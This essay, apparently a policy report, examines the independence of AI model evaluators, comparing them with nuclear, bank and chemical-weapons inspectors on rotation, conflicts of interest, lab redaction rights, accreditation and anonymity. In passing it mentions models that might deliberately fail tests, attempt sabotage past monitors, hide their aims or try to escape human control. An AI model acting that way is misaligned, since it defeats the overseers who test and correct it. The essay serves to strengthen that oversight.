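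Lawyers at the SEC, the markets regulator, mostly behaved as the schooling theory predicts. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 of them through 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally pursued their cases harder, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Trial lawyers can show their skill by winning in public, whereas a patent examiner who rejects a weak application impresses nobody outside the office and annoys the applicant.

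None of these studies assigned future jobs at random, so an unmeasured trait could explain some of the results. For example, a firm might hire an examiner who already admired its work. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao came closer to isolating cause in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022). American federal employees face stricter limits on later jobs once their salary passes a threshold, and an unusually large number of salaries were just below it. In the agencies with the most power over well-paid industries, about a third of regulators appeared to give up some pay to avoid the restriction. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. So cooling-off rules matter to inspectors, and some will change their career plans to avoid them.

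AI evaluators look more like the patent examiners than the trial lawyers. Much of their work is confidential, and only a handful of labs pay the highest salaries for their skills, so an evaluator can guess who the next employer might be. Evaluators also have a reason to be strict, because exposing a dangerous flaw makes them better known, but only if the lab lets the finding be published.

### Do newcomers find more?

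*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and also when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection. Inspectors were not assigned at random, so part of the difference on repeat visits may reflect which factories got the same inspector again.

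Evidence from company audits is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) examined Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made before companies published their accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last. The departing partner did not bring a new perspective, but knew that a successor would soon review the files. An inspectorate could get the same benefit without rotation by having a second inspector review the work.

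In the United States, lead audit partners must hand over a client after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, and found no general decline in quality as partners approached the limit and little sign of improvement afterwards. Audit firms may have managed the handovers well enough to hide any effect. The study can't show what would happen without a limit, because almost no partner in it stayed for 15 years.

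A new examiner can also reach a different verdict without being more independent. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue, 2024) found that American bank ratings depended partly on who the examiner was, even when banks were in similar condition. Examiners weighted factors such as capital and management quality differently. When a new inspector writes a tough report, they may have found something the previous inspector overlooked, or they may just be stricter.

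### What rotation costs

The NRC has repeatedly changed its rotation policy over more than forty years. It began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978, and Congress worried that they would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff. According to *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), the commission first limited tours to three years, then raised the limit to five in 1981. In 1983 the GAO objected that inspectors needed one or two years to get to know a plant, and the commission dropped the fixed limit. It restored the five-year limit in 1988 and was preparing a trial of a seven-year limit when Callan wrote.

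The GAO's objection is easy to put into numbers:

share of a tour at full proficiency = 1 − (time needed to learn the site ÷ length of the tour)

If an inspector takes one to two years to learn a plant, they work at full proficiency for between a third and two thirds of a three-year tour, 60 to 80 per cent of a five-year tour, and 80 to 90 per cent of a ten-year tour. Each extra year adds less than the one before. Extending a tour from three years to five adds 13 to 27 percentage points, while extending it from five to ten adds another 10 to 20 but gives the inspector five more years to make friends at the plant. No one has measured how fast independence declines, so we can't calculate the best tour length from these figures.

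Callan believed the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements to support this. Many inspectors were leaving long before they reached the limit. In November 1997, resident inspectors had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years, and senior resident inspectors for 2.1 years. In the year to September 1997, 22 per cent left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier.

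Concerns about recruitment eventually led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to relax its limit on how long inspectors can stay at one plant. Commissioner Hanson (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, complained that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. That September the commission raised the limit to ten years and ordered a later review of whether the change had worked, according to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*. A 2024 revision had already weakened the limit by letting managers send an inspector back to the same plant for another tour, even without a posting elsewhere in between, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General found. The seven-year maximum stayed in a different manual, and the inspector general criticised the inconsistency.

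The NRC also extended the ten-year maximum to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants and added guidance on objectivity (NRC, 2026). Its manual for these inspectors requires them to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site and suggests that outgoing inspectors overlap with their replacements for about three months (NRC, 2026). Even a week away can be hard to arrange. The NRC's metric for inspectors' experience at other sites fell into the red range in 2025, which the agency blamed on a government shutdown.

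The problem is harder for international inspectorates, because their time limits end a person's employment. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews UN bodies, found that the IAEA normally kept professional staff for five years, or seven in exceptional cases, but could offer some of them long-term contracts. In its safeguards department, which employs the nuclear inspectors, 54 per cent of professionals had long-term contracts. The agency calculated that hiring two people for seven years each was €76,000 cheaper than keeping one for 14. But some key staff had left without handing over essential information, which seriously disrupted their departments' work.

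The benefits the UN Joint Inspection Unit listed were fresh technical knowledge, room for younger and more varied recruits, and a way to shed weak performers. It did not list independence. VCDNP's *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), from a Vienna research centre, warns that strict limits on how long inspectors serve may weaken their independence from national interests. It doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that an inspector who must leave in year seven will need another job, and the obvious employer is often a government or a national nuclear company. The centre suggests moving inspectors around inside the agency or sending them on sabbaticals. According to the GAO, the agency's personnel practices were making it harder to recruit and keep critical inspection staff as early as 2005.

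The OPCW has kept its seven-year rule but repeatedly added exceptions. An earlier OPCW decision let some staff who dealt with the destruction of chemical weapons stay for up to ten years. In 2023 its members allowed extensions of up to three years for at most ten posts at a time (OPCW, 2023). That year 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their terms, and the pandemic had left junior inspectors short of field experience. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) therefore renewed permission to bring former inspectors back for up to three years, in no more than a fifth of inspector posts. The OPCW (2025) then allowed former staff to fill up to 20 posts for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away.

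Opponents of rehiring cared more about fairness between countries than about capture. In *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), Gordon and Ward Neiman, who led the talks, record the worry that rehiring former staff would further disadvantage under-represented regions. A seven-year limit opens jobs to other nationalities, and states will defend it for that reason whether or not it makes inspectors more honest.

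### How long should an evaluator stay inside an AI lab?

Bank-style limits would be irrelevant to postings as short as Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI or Apollo Research's four months. At that length, unfamiliarity with the lab is a bigger danger than friendship with its staff, because a newcomer who doesn't know where to look depends on the staff for directions. If an evaluator needs four weeks to learn a lab's systems, a six-week posting leaves two weeks at full proficiency, a third of the total, while a four-month posting leaves about three quarters. The four weeks are a guess, since nobody has published a measurement.

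Rotating inspectors also loses less expertise at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant. A nuclear plant may run for decades with much the same equipment, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, while knowledge of how a lab trains its models can go out of date within months. But some experience remains useful, because an evaluator who has seen one model go from early training to release can notice when the lab skips a step on the next.

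A reasonable starting point would be a posting of about a year, long enough to cover at least one model from training to release. Half the team could change every six months, with a few weeks' overlap, so that some evaluators always know the lab. Evaluators could then spend at least six months away before returning to the same lab. These numbers rest on judgement rather than evidence, and an inspectorate should revise them once it has data on how long new evaluators take to learn the work and whether they report different problems.

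A bank examiner can rotate to another bank, but an AI evaluator who moves directly from one lab to its closest competitor could carry trade secrets, and labs would object. Evaluators could instead spend time in their own office between the two assignments, working on public models or designing tests. Rotating individual evaluators also leaves their company with the same reason to be lenient towards a lab whose cooperation it needs next year. European Union law addresses a similar problem in auditing by requiring listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years. There are too few capable AI evaluators to copy that rule soon, but a second organisation could recheck a sample of the first one's work.

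A one-year cooling-off period seems about right for anyone who has seen test plans or unreleased models, because most of those plans will be out of date by then. The ban should cover only the labs the person inspected, since an industry-wide ban would leave many experts without comparable work. The inspectorate may also have to pay people while they wait. It should take evaluators off a lab's case as soon as they begin discussing a job there, because a ban that starts on their last day doesn't prevent favours before then.

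Private evaluators may be unable to impose even a one-year cooling-off period like the one for bank examiners. METR and most American frontier labs are based in California, where employers generally can't enforce a contract that stops a former employee from taking another lawful job. The rule binds bank examiners because Congress wrote it into law, and AI evaluators would probably need a similar law.

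## How independent are today's AI evaluators?

No lab owns METR or Transluce or dictates their conclusions, but evaluators are much less independent in other ways. Lab employees donate to some of them, staff move between labs and evaluators, and a lab can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. American evaluators also mostly follow rules they wrote themselves.

### The evaluators' own standard

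The main set of rules is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and colleagues published in December 2025. They wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the think tank RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

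Stosz works for Transluce and Foster for METR, so they have to follow the rules they wrote. Young professions often start by writing their own rules. American accountants largely policed themselves until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

AEF-1 bars the lab under test from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Most of its other rules on independence concern disclosure. An evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. With each evaluation, it must also disclose potential conflicts, including shares in the lab, and say whether anyone on the project "simultaneously" works for the lab or a direct competitor.

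Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and outsiders can't easily check the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to public records of evaluation projects, but it had to judge independence by outward signs because the contracts are secret.

In September 2026, after the labs promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, the AI Evaluator Forum set out conditions for that work in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab and take no payment that depends on its findings. The letter, which is not binding, also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when a lab dislikes the results.

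Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. But operational dependence is hard to avoid when evaluators study unreleased models that only the lab can provide.

### Transluce's donors

In 2025 Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings. The labs themselves gave Transluce no money that year. The policy allows Transluce to do paid evaluations if it discloses them, but it had not done any as of November 2026.

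Losing the Anthropic donors would cost Transluce about a third of its income. The influence this gives them depends partly on how many there are, which the policy doesn't specify. One person who gave nearly all of that money would have far more influence than fifty who each gave a little.

The figures may also understate the connection, because the policy counts donors as lab employees only if they worked at the lab when they gave. The 32 per cent would exclude a gift from an engineer who had left Anthropic a month earlier and kept the shares, or from an outside investor.

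Transluce does its embedded work at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. If the donors' interests affected that work, Transluce would have more reason to be harsh than lenient. There seems to be no public evidence of bias in either direction, but OpenAI could cite the donors' interests to discredit a bad result.

Transluce is stricter with its staff than AEF-1 requires. It takes people off the evaluation of a lab if the lab employs them, or if they, a spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in the lab. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce then decides whether to take the person off the evaluation or have someone check their work more closely.

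### An evaluator in job talks

METR does not accept payment from labs, but it accepts free use of their models. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it used this free access mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews.

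One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, according to METR disclosures that the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) cites in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, which was correct because someone in job talks isn't yet an employee. So METR followed the standard and also disclosed the job talks voluntarily. Bak-Coleman doesn't say how much this evaluator contributed or whether METR restricted the person's role.

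Older professions have binding rules on job talks rather than leaving them to the employer's judgement. An American official who is negotiating for a job with a company commits a crime by working on a matter that affects that company's finances. A CAISI employee in job talks with Anthropic would therefore have to stop work on Anthropic. Auditors of listed companies must tell their firm when they begin job talks with a company they audit, and the firm must take them off the audit. AEF-1 has no specific question about job talks.

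The standard doesn't address past jobs either. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report on four labs, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this researcher's earlier job at OpenAI.

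Neither example shows that anyone changed a finding. Former employees often know where a lab's problems are, and some leave because they dislike how it operates, so they could be biased for or against it. Barring them all would be a mistake in a field with so few experts, but disclosure would take almost no effort. The scientific journal *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites as a model, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

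### Shareholders and sisters

AEF-1's rule on control applies to the lab under test but not to its competitors. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, as an example. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI.

No public document shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. A small shareholder may have no say in a company's work and no right to see its clients' secrets. But leaks are as much of a concern here as bias, because Goodfire has closer access to OpenAI's model weights than the other three evaluators do. Goodfire had announced the investment publicly, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and accepted the risk.

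The standard also has a gap around family ties. It covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in a lab to his sister and then founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The man also worries that the lab won't invite him back if his report is unfavourable. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

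An honest evaluator would probably disclose the sister anyway, under AEF-1's general duty to report potential conflicts. Specific questions are more useful with people who would rather not disclose, because leaving out something they were directly asked about would clearly be a lie.

### How much do the critics prove?

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how the forum's members are funded. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. When people involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman wrote the second post about its gaps.

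The connections are mostly public, and the post links to sources for them. The claim that they bias evaluations is an inference. Bak-Coleman bases it on the structure of these connections rather than on anyone's conduct, and asks readers how they would feel about oil companies in the same arrangement. Research in medicine gives the worry some support. A Cochrane review linked in the post found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

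But drug companies sponsor trials of products they want to sell, whereas many donors to AI safety charities give because they think AI is dangerous. Some of these donors also own shares in AI companies. Their fears could lead evaluators to overstate the risks, and their shareholdings could lead evaluators to understate them, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", has reason to worry about bias in either direction.

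The donors' interests could also affect which risks anyone tests for. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Gyges makes a harsher case against METR, arguing that under the rules for accountants it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Besides the social ties described earlier, METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR didn't specify in its disclosure who has these ties or how close they are, so outsiders can't tell whether Gyges is right.

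Gyges also argues that free tokens are a form of payment. Tokens do have value, as the theft of METR's key in March showed, but METR can't pay salaries with them, and it needs them to run the models it tests. A fairer criticism is that the labs decide how many tokens an evaluator gets.

The argument about METR's funding is weaker. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that the charity Coefficient Giving funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits this can't be proved. Some of METR's money does come indirectly from people who profit if Anthropic does well, but the grant isn't evidence that they asked for anything in return.

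METR's best reply to doubts about its independence is its record. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey the report relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

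So far, METR has kept its access despite its criticism. It is harder to guess how Anthropic would react to a finding that delayed a profitable release. Unlike a bank, which can't expel its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the labs affects some of its judgement calls.

METR counts something as a conflict of interest if a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details. This is a good test, but METR's own staff apply it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The review would cost little relative to the importance of the work, and it would replace much of the speculation with facts.

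### What the labs may cut

A redaction right is a lab's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's published report. Evaluators accept it in return for access. It protects trade secrets, but a lab could also use it to remove embarrassing findings.

| Terms | What the lab may remove | Limits on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's open letter | Material that would harm intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | The redaction process must have a time limit |
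| Anthropic, for METR's November assessment | Any non-public information | METR may reveal that Anthropic removed something, and whether its findings depended on it |
| OpenAI, for its four embedded evaluators | Confidential information | Evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI may request a delay |

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, and readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk.

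Readers still can't check whether the evidence supports those conclusions. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. An outside expert who saw the same evidence might reasonably have chosen a different number.

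One public comparison shows why outsiders' access is valuable. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

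Anthropic could have removed this comparison because it came from a non-public document. It deserves credit for leaving it in, but a safeguard that depends on the lab's goodwill may fail when a finding is more damaging.

Secrecy also does more harm in AI evaluation than in accounting. Accountants can publish a one-page opinion without showing their working papers because they apply detailed common standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. On this view, evaluators should publish their evidence before they issue verdicts.

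Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution. The lab would make specific safety claims, and evaluators would test them and publish the results. For example, if a lab claimed that its monitoring caught 95 per cent of sabotage attempts, an evaluator could report a rate of 60 per cent without describing the monitor. This works less well for broad questions, such as whether a model has hidden aims, where the evidence is a collection of ambiguous clues.

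Anthropic's current terms may let it remove less than the terms for the November assessment, which METR began in August. When Anthropic announced its new arrangement in October, EconoTimes described a power to remove "certain sensitive findings" rather than anything non-public. OpenAI's terms look broadly similar to Anthropic's, but its evaluators have only just started, so nobody outside knows what the company will count as confidential. The time limit the forum wants would help with both labs, because training secrets go out of date and the evidence could then be published.

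### Who do government evaluators answer to?

CAISSI does not depend on donations from lab employees, and its staff must obey federal conflict-of-interest law. Its independence from politics is less secure. The centre began inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, which has long been known for technical work at some distance from politics, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

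The White House has good reasons to want to hear quickly about a dangerous model. But it also negotiated the accord with the labs and has promoted American AI as a national interest, so it may not welcome a finding that one of them has broken its promises. Informal reporting makes interference harder to detect, because if an adviser asks by phone for a softer conclusion, there may be no document for Congress or a court to examine.

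The request alone doesn't show that anyone has interfered with a finding. A simple protection would be to keep a written record of every contact between CAISI and the White House about a model under test, and to give the White House the finished results at the same time as the lab. The UK AISI faces similar pressure because it belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in the country.

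### Should evaluators need a licence?

Commercial auditors instead answer doubts about independence with accreditation. An accreditation body checks that an auditor has competent staff, follows a published procedure and controls its conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors.

Fortune disclosed that Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Entry rules based on accreditation would give such firms more work and might exclude unaccredited competitors. Schellman has also certified a frontier lab, Anthropic, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These interests don't make the argument wrong, since the accord would let a lab hire a weak auditor.

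Accreditation would test the wrong skills if it copied existing standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how it records decisions. An auditor can be good at checking this and not know how to tell whether a model is deliberately failing a test. METR's researchers are stronger at technical testing than at auditing management procedures. Any licence should therefore test technical ability as well as knowledge of procedure, and small research groups should be able to qualify without a large compliance department.

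Accreditation does not make auditors financially independent if labs still choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* therefore proposes one body to provide both accreditation and funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

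An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a change could matter a lot. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than an AI model's intentions.

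A central fund could still take its money from the labs. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the nuclear industry, and the OCC is funded largely by fees from banks. Unlike a donor to Transluce, a nuclear plant can't stop paying because it dislikes its inspector.

Governments have been slower to set rules for the evaluators than for the labs. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a European AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators. In the US Senate, John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have the federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside checks and set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying the people who do them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk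 Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Neither bill would stop a lab from choosing its own private evaluator.

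## Should inspectors be anonymous?

Most AI evaluators should sign their work. Because METR publishes its researchers' names, Joe Bak-Coleman could point out that one of them had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report about OpenAI. But a published name also gives a foreign intelligence service someone to approach, so a few evaluators have good reason to stay anonymous.

An inspectorate can hide an inspector's name from the public, from the company under inspection, or from both. This is separate from whether the company knows that a test is under way. A food inspector, for example, can arrive without warning and still show an identity card at the kitchen door.

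### Who knows the names?

International inspectors have almost no anonymity from the governments they inspect. States learn the names when inspectors are designated. Iran's safeguards agreement, *INFCIRC/214*, requires the IAEA to give the names again when it announces a visit, usually a day or a week ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to send its inspectors' names to all 193 member states, so nearly every government in the world has a list of them.

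The public rarely learns who the inspectors are. Both organisations publish findings in their own name, and the IAEA treats the details of inspections as confidential.

A bank's managers know their examiners, who work in the bank's offices and question its staff. American rules keep examination reports secret, so the bank's customers usually don't see the examiner's name or conclusions.

AI evaluators are unusually open about who they are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's test methods, lists five authors, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists dozens of contributors. Researchers build careers on published work, so an inspectorate that forbade them to sign theirs would find it harder to hire them. The National Security Agency is the likely exception. A 1959 law lets it keep its employees'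 names secret, so the public may never learn who runs the classified test of AI models.

### How the OPCW protects the team that names attackers

In 2019 the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. This work is more dangerous than checking a chemical factory's records, because the team effectively accuses people of war crimes. Its first report (OPCW, 2020) concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah twice in March 2017 and chlorine on its hospital once.

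The OPCW described the team to its member states without naming anyone. In a 2019 note, it listed the 13 nationalities of the team and its support staff, described their skills and reported that half were women. None came from Syria or the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States could therefore judge whether the team was balanced, but not whether any particular investigator was competent. The list may also have revealed more than the OPCW intended, since a government that already has the names of OPCW inspectors can look for the only South Korean with the right experience.

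OPCW investigators could open only the files they needed, on computers with no connection to outside networks. The system kept a record of their actions that nobody could alter. One reason the OPCW gave for these rules was the safety of staff and of outsiders who helped them. It also withheld the names of the laboratories it used and of any organisation that had not agreed to be named.

The team's head, a Mexican lawyer named Santiago Oñate Laborde, was publicly known, and Syria denied him a visa, according to The New Arab's *Syrian regime rejects visa to chemical weapons inspector* (2019). Hiding his name would have made no difference, because Syria rejected the whole team and its mandate. But Syria later turned down a single member of another OPCW team, who had gone there repeatedly over seven years, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). A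 government can single out an experienced inspector only if it knows the inspector's identity.

### Would anonymity have stopped the threats?

Public anonymity would have prevented few of the documented threats against inspectors, because most of the people behind them either already knew the inspector or did not care who the inspector was.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, is the best-known target. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iranian officials and media called for his arrest and trial. *IAEA chief gets Austrian Cobra police protection over 'unspecified threat'* (Blackburn, 2025) reported that an Austrian counter-terrorism police unit was guarding him by August. The agency could not confirm where the threat came from. Iran International's *Grossi gets 24/7 protect over Iran threat* relays a Wall Street Journal report that attributed it to Iran,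 citing unnamed sources. The head of an inspectorate has to appear in public, so he needs bodyguards because anonymity can't protect him.

Ordinary inspectors have faced harassment from guards at the sites they visit. In 2021, diplomats said that security staff at Iran's Natanz plant had subjected a female inspector to a needlessly intrusive search and that there had been further incidents, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Calls Iran’s Treatment of Watchdog’s Inspectors ‘Unacceptable’*. Iran replied that it had tightened security after an explosion at the plant that April. The IAEA called the incidents unacceptable but did not describe them or give the inspectors' sex. This protected the inspectors' privacy but left outsiders relying on unnamed diplomats for the facts.

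Keeping inspectors' names secret does not protect them from attackers who target a building or a marked car. In March 2026 the UN warned of credible threats against several sites in Syria, including the Damascus hotel where the OPCW had its offices and lodged its staff. The OPCW (2026) had brought its people home ten days earlier because security was worsening, and it suspended its work in the country. In 2014 a bomb and gunfire hit an OPCW convoy in Syria.

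Anonymity helps most against strangers who are looking for someone to approach. In November 2012 a hacker group calling itself Parastoo broke into an old IAEA server and published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The group demanded that the experts sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. Intelligence services can also find targets without hacking. Britain's MI5 said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through LinkedIn. Listing evaluators on the front of a report would make them easier for such recruiters to find. Whoever sent fraudulent messages to METR's staff in May 2026 also had to know whom to contact.

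There seems to be no public record of a threat of violence against an AI evaluator. Public attacks on evaluators have mostly concerned their money, friends and beliefs, as in the criticisms by Gyges and Bak-Coleman. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the American standards agency were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute, because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano had founded the organisation that METR grew out of. The government appointed him anyway. This must have been unpleasant for him, but the public is entitled to argue about who holds such a post.

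Keeping inspectors anonymous to the public also does not prevent job offers from the inspected firm, which were the most common way inspectors were approached in the finance cases. KPMG and Goldman Sachs could hire inspectors because the firms knew who the inspectors were.

### What anonymity hides

If an inspectorate also hides its inspectors' names from the company under inspection, the company would find it harder to bribe or threaten them, or to prepare for a particular inspector's habits. Bank examiners weigh the same facts differently, so a bank that knows who is coming knows which papers to improve before the visit. A lab could do the same if it learned that one evaluator always reads the monitoring records and another never does.

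Embedded evaluators can't have this kind of anonymity, because they need badges and accounts, and the lab has its own reasons to check who is in the building. Such anonymity is realistic only for people who design or mark tests outside the lab.

Anonymity makes it much harder for outsiders to judge an inspector. The OPCW ran into this problem in 2019, when somebody leaked an engineering assessment that conflicted with its findings on the Douma attack. Its press office would not discuss individual staff, citing their "privacy, safety, and security", according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*. A dispute followed over whether the assessment's author had belonged to the investigating team and was qualified to contradict it. The OPCW referred to him only as "Inspector A", and readers had to take one side's word about his role and qualifications.

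Peru's experience with anonymous judges was worse. From 1992 it tried people accused of terrorism before "faceless" judges, who sat behind one-way glass and spoke through voice distorters. The judges were in real danger, since guerrillas had murdered officials. But in 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice in *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru*, partly because defendants could not tell whether a judge was competent or had a conflict of interest. A company facing a bad evaluation has much less at stake than a prisoner, but it could fairly make the same complaint about anonymous inspectors.

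### Names that only an oversight body knows

One compromise is to give the inspectors' names to an oversight body but not to the public. Scientific journals do something similar, since the editor knows who reviewed a paper and the author usually doesn't. For a government centre, the oversight body could be an inspector general or a parliamentary committee. A private evaluator could use an outside accounting firm, like the one Gyges wants METR to hire to review its conflicts of interest.

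The oversight body would check each evaluator's qualifications, past jobs and investments, and investigate complaints. The public report could then state, for example, that five people did the work, that one of them had worked for the lab within the past four years, and that this person had no part in the conclusions. Readers would learn more about conflicts of interest from this than from five names alone.

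The weakness is that a few officials would replace many curious readers. Bak-Coleman's objections to the evaluators' own checklist came from outside the group that wrote it, and an overseer who wants to avoid conflict might never raise such objections. A secret register is also a valuable target for theft. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

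Inspectors should be named unless there is a good reason to keep their names secret. The case for secrecy is strong for evaluators with relatives living under a government that threatens families, and for anyone who handles model weights or classified tests. The lead evaluator should always sign the findings, as Oñate in effect did for the OPCW's team, so that one person answers for them.

### Testing without warning

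Covert tests can show how organisations behave when they don't know they are being checked. In 2007 investigators from the GAO invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission granted it within about a month without visiting the company, which had no real premises. The investigators then forged copies of the licence that left out the limit on purchases, and found suppliers willing to sell.

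The simplest covert test of an AI model uses an ordinary-looking account. The evaluator pays the normal price under an unremarkable name, spreads the questions over several weeks and gets the same product as any other customer. This can matter because a developer may submit a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. That version came second, far above the one Meta released to the public. Meta had called the submitted model experimental, but many readers took the ranking to apply to the public one.

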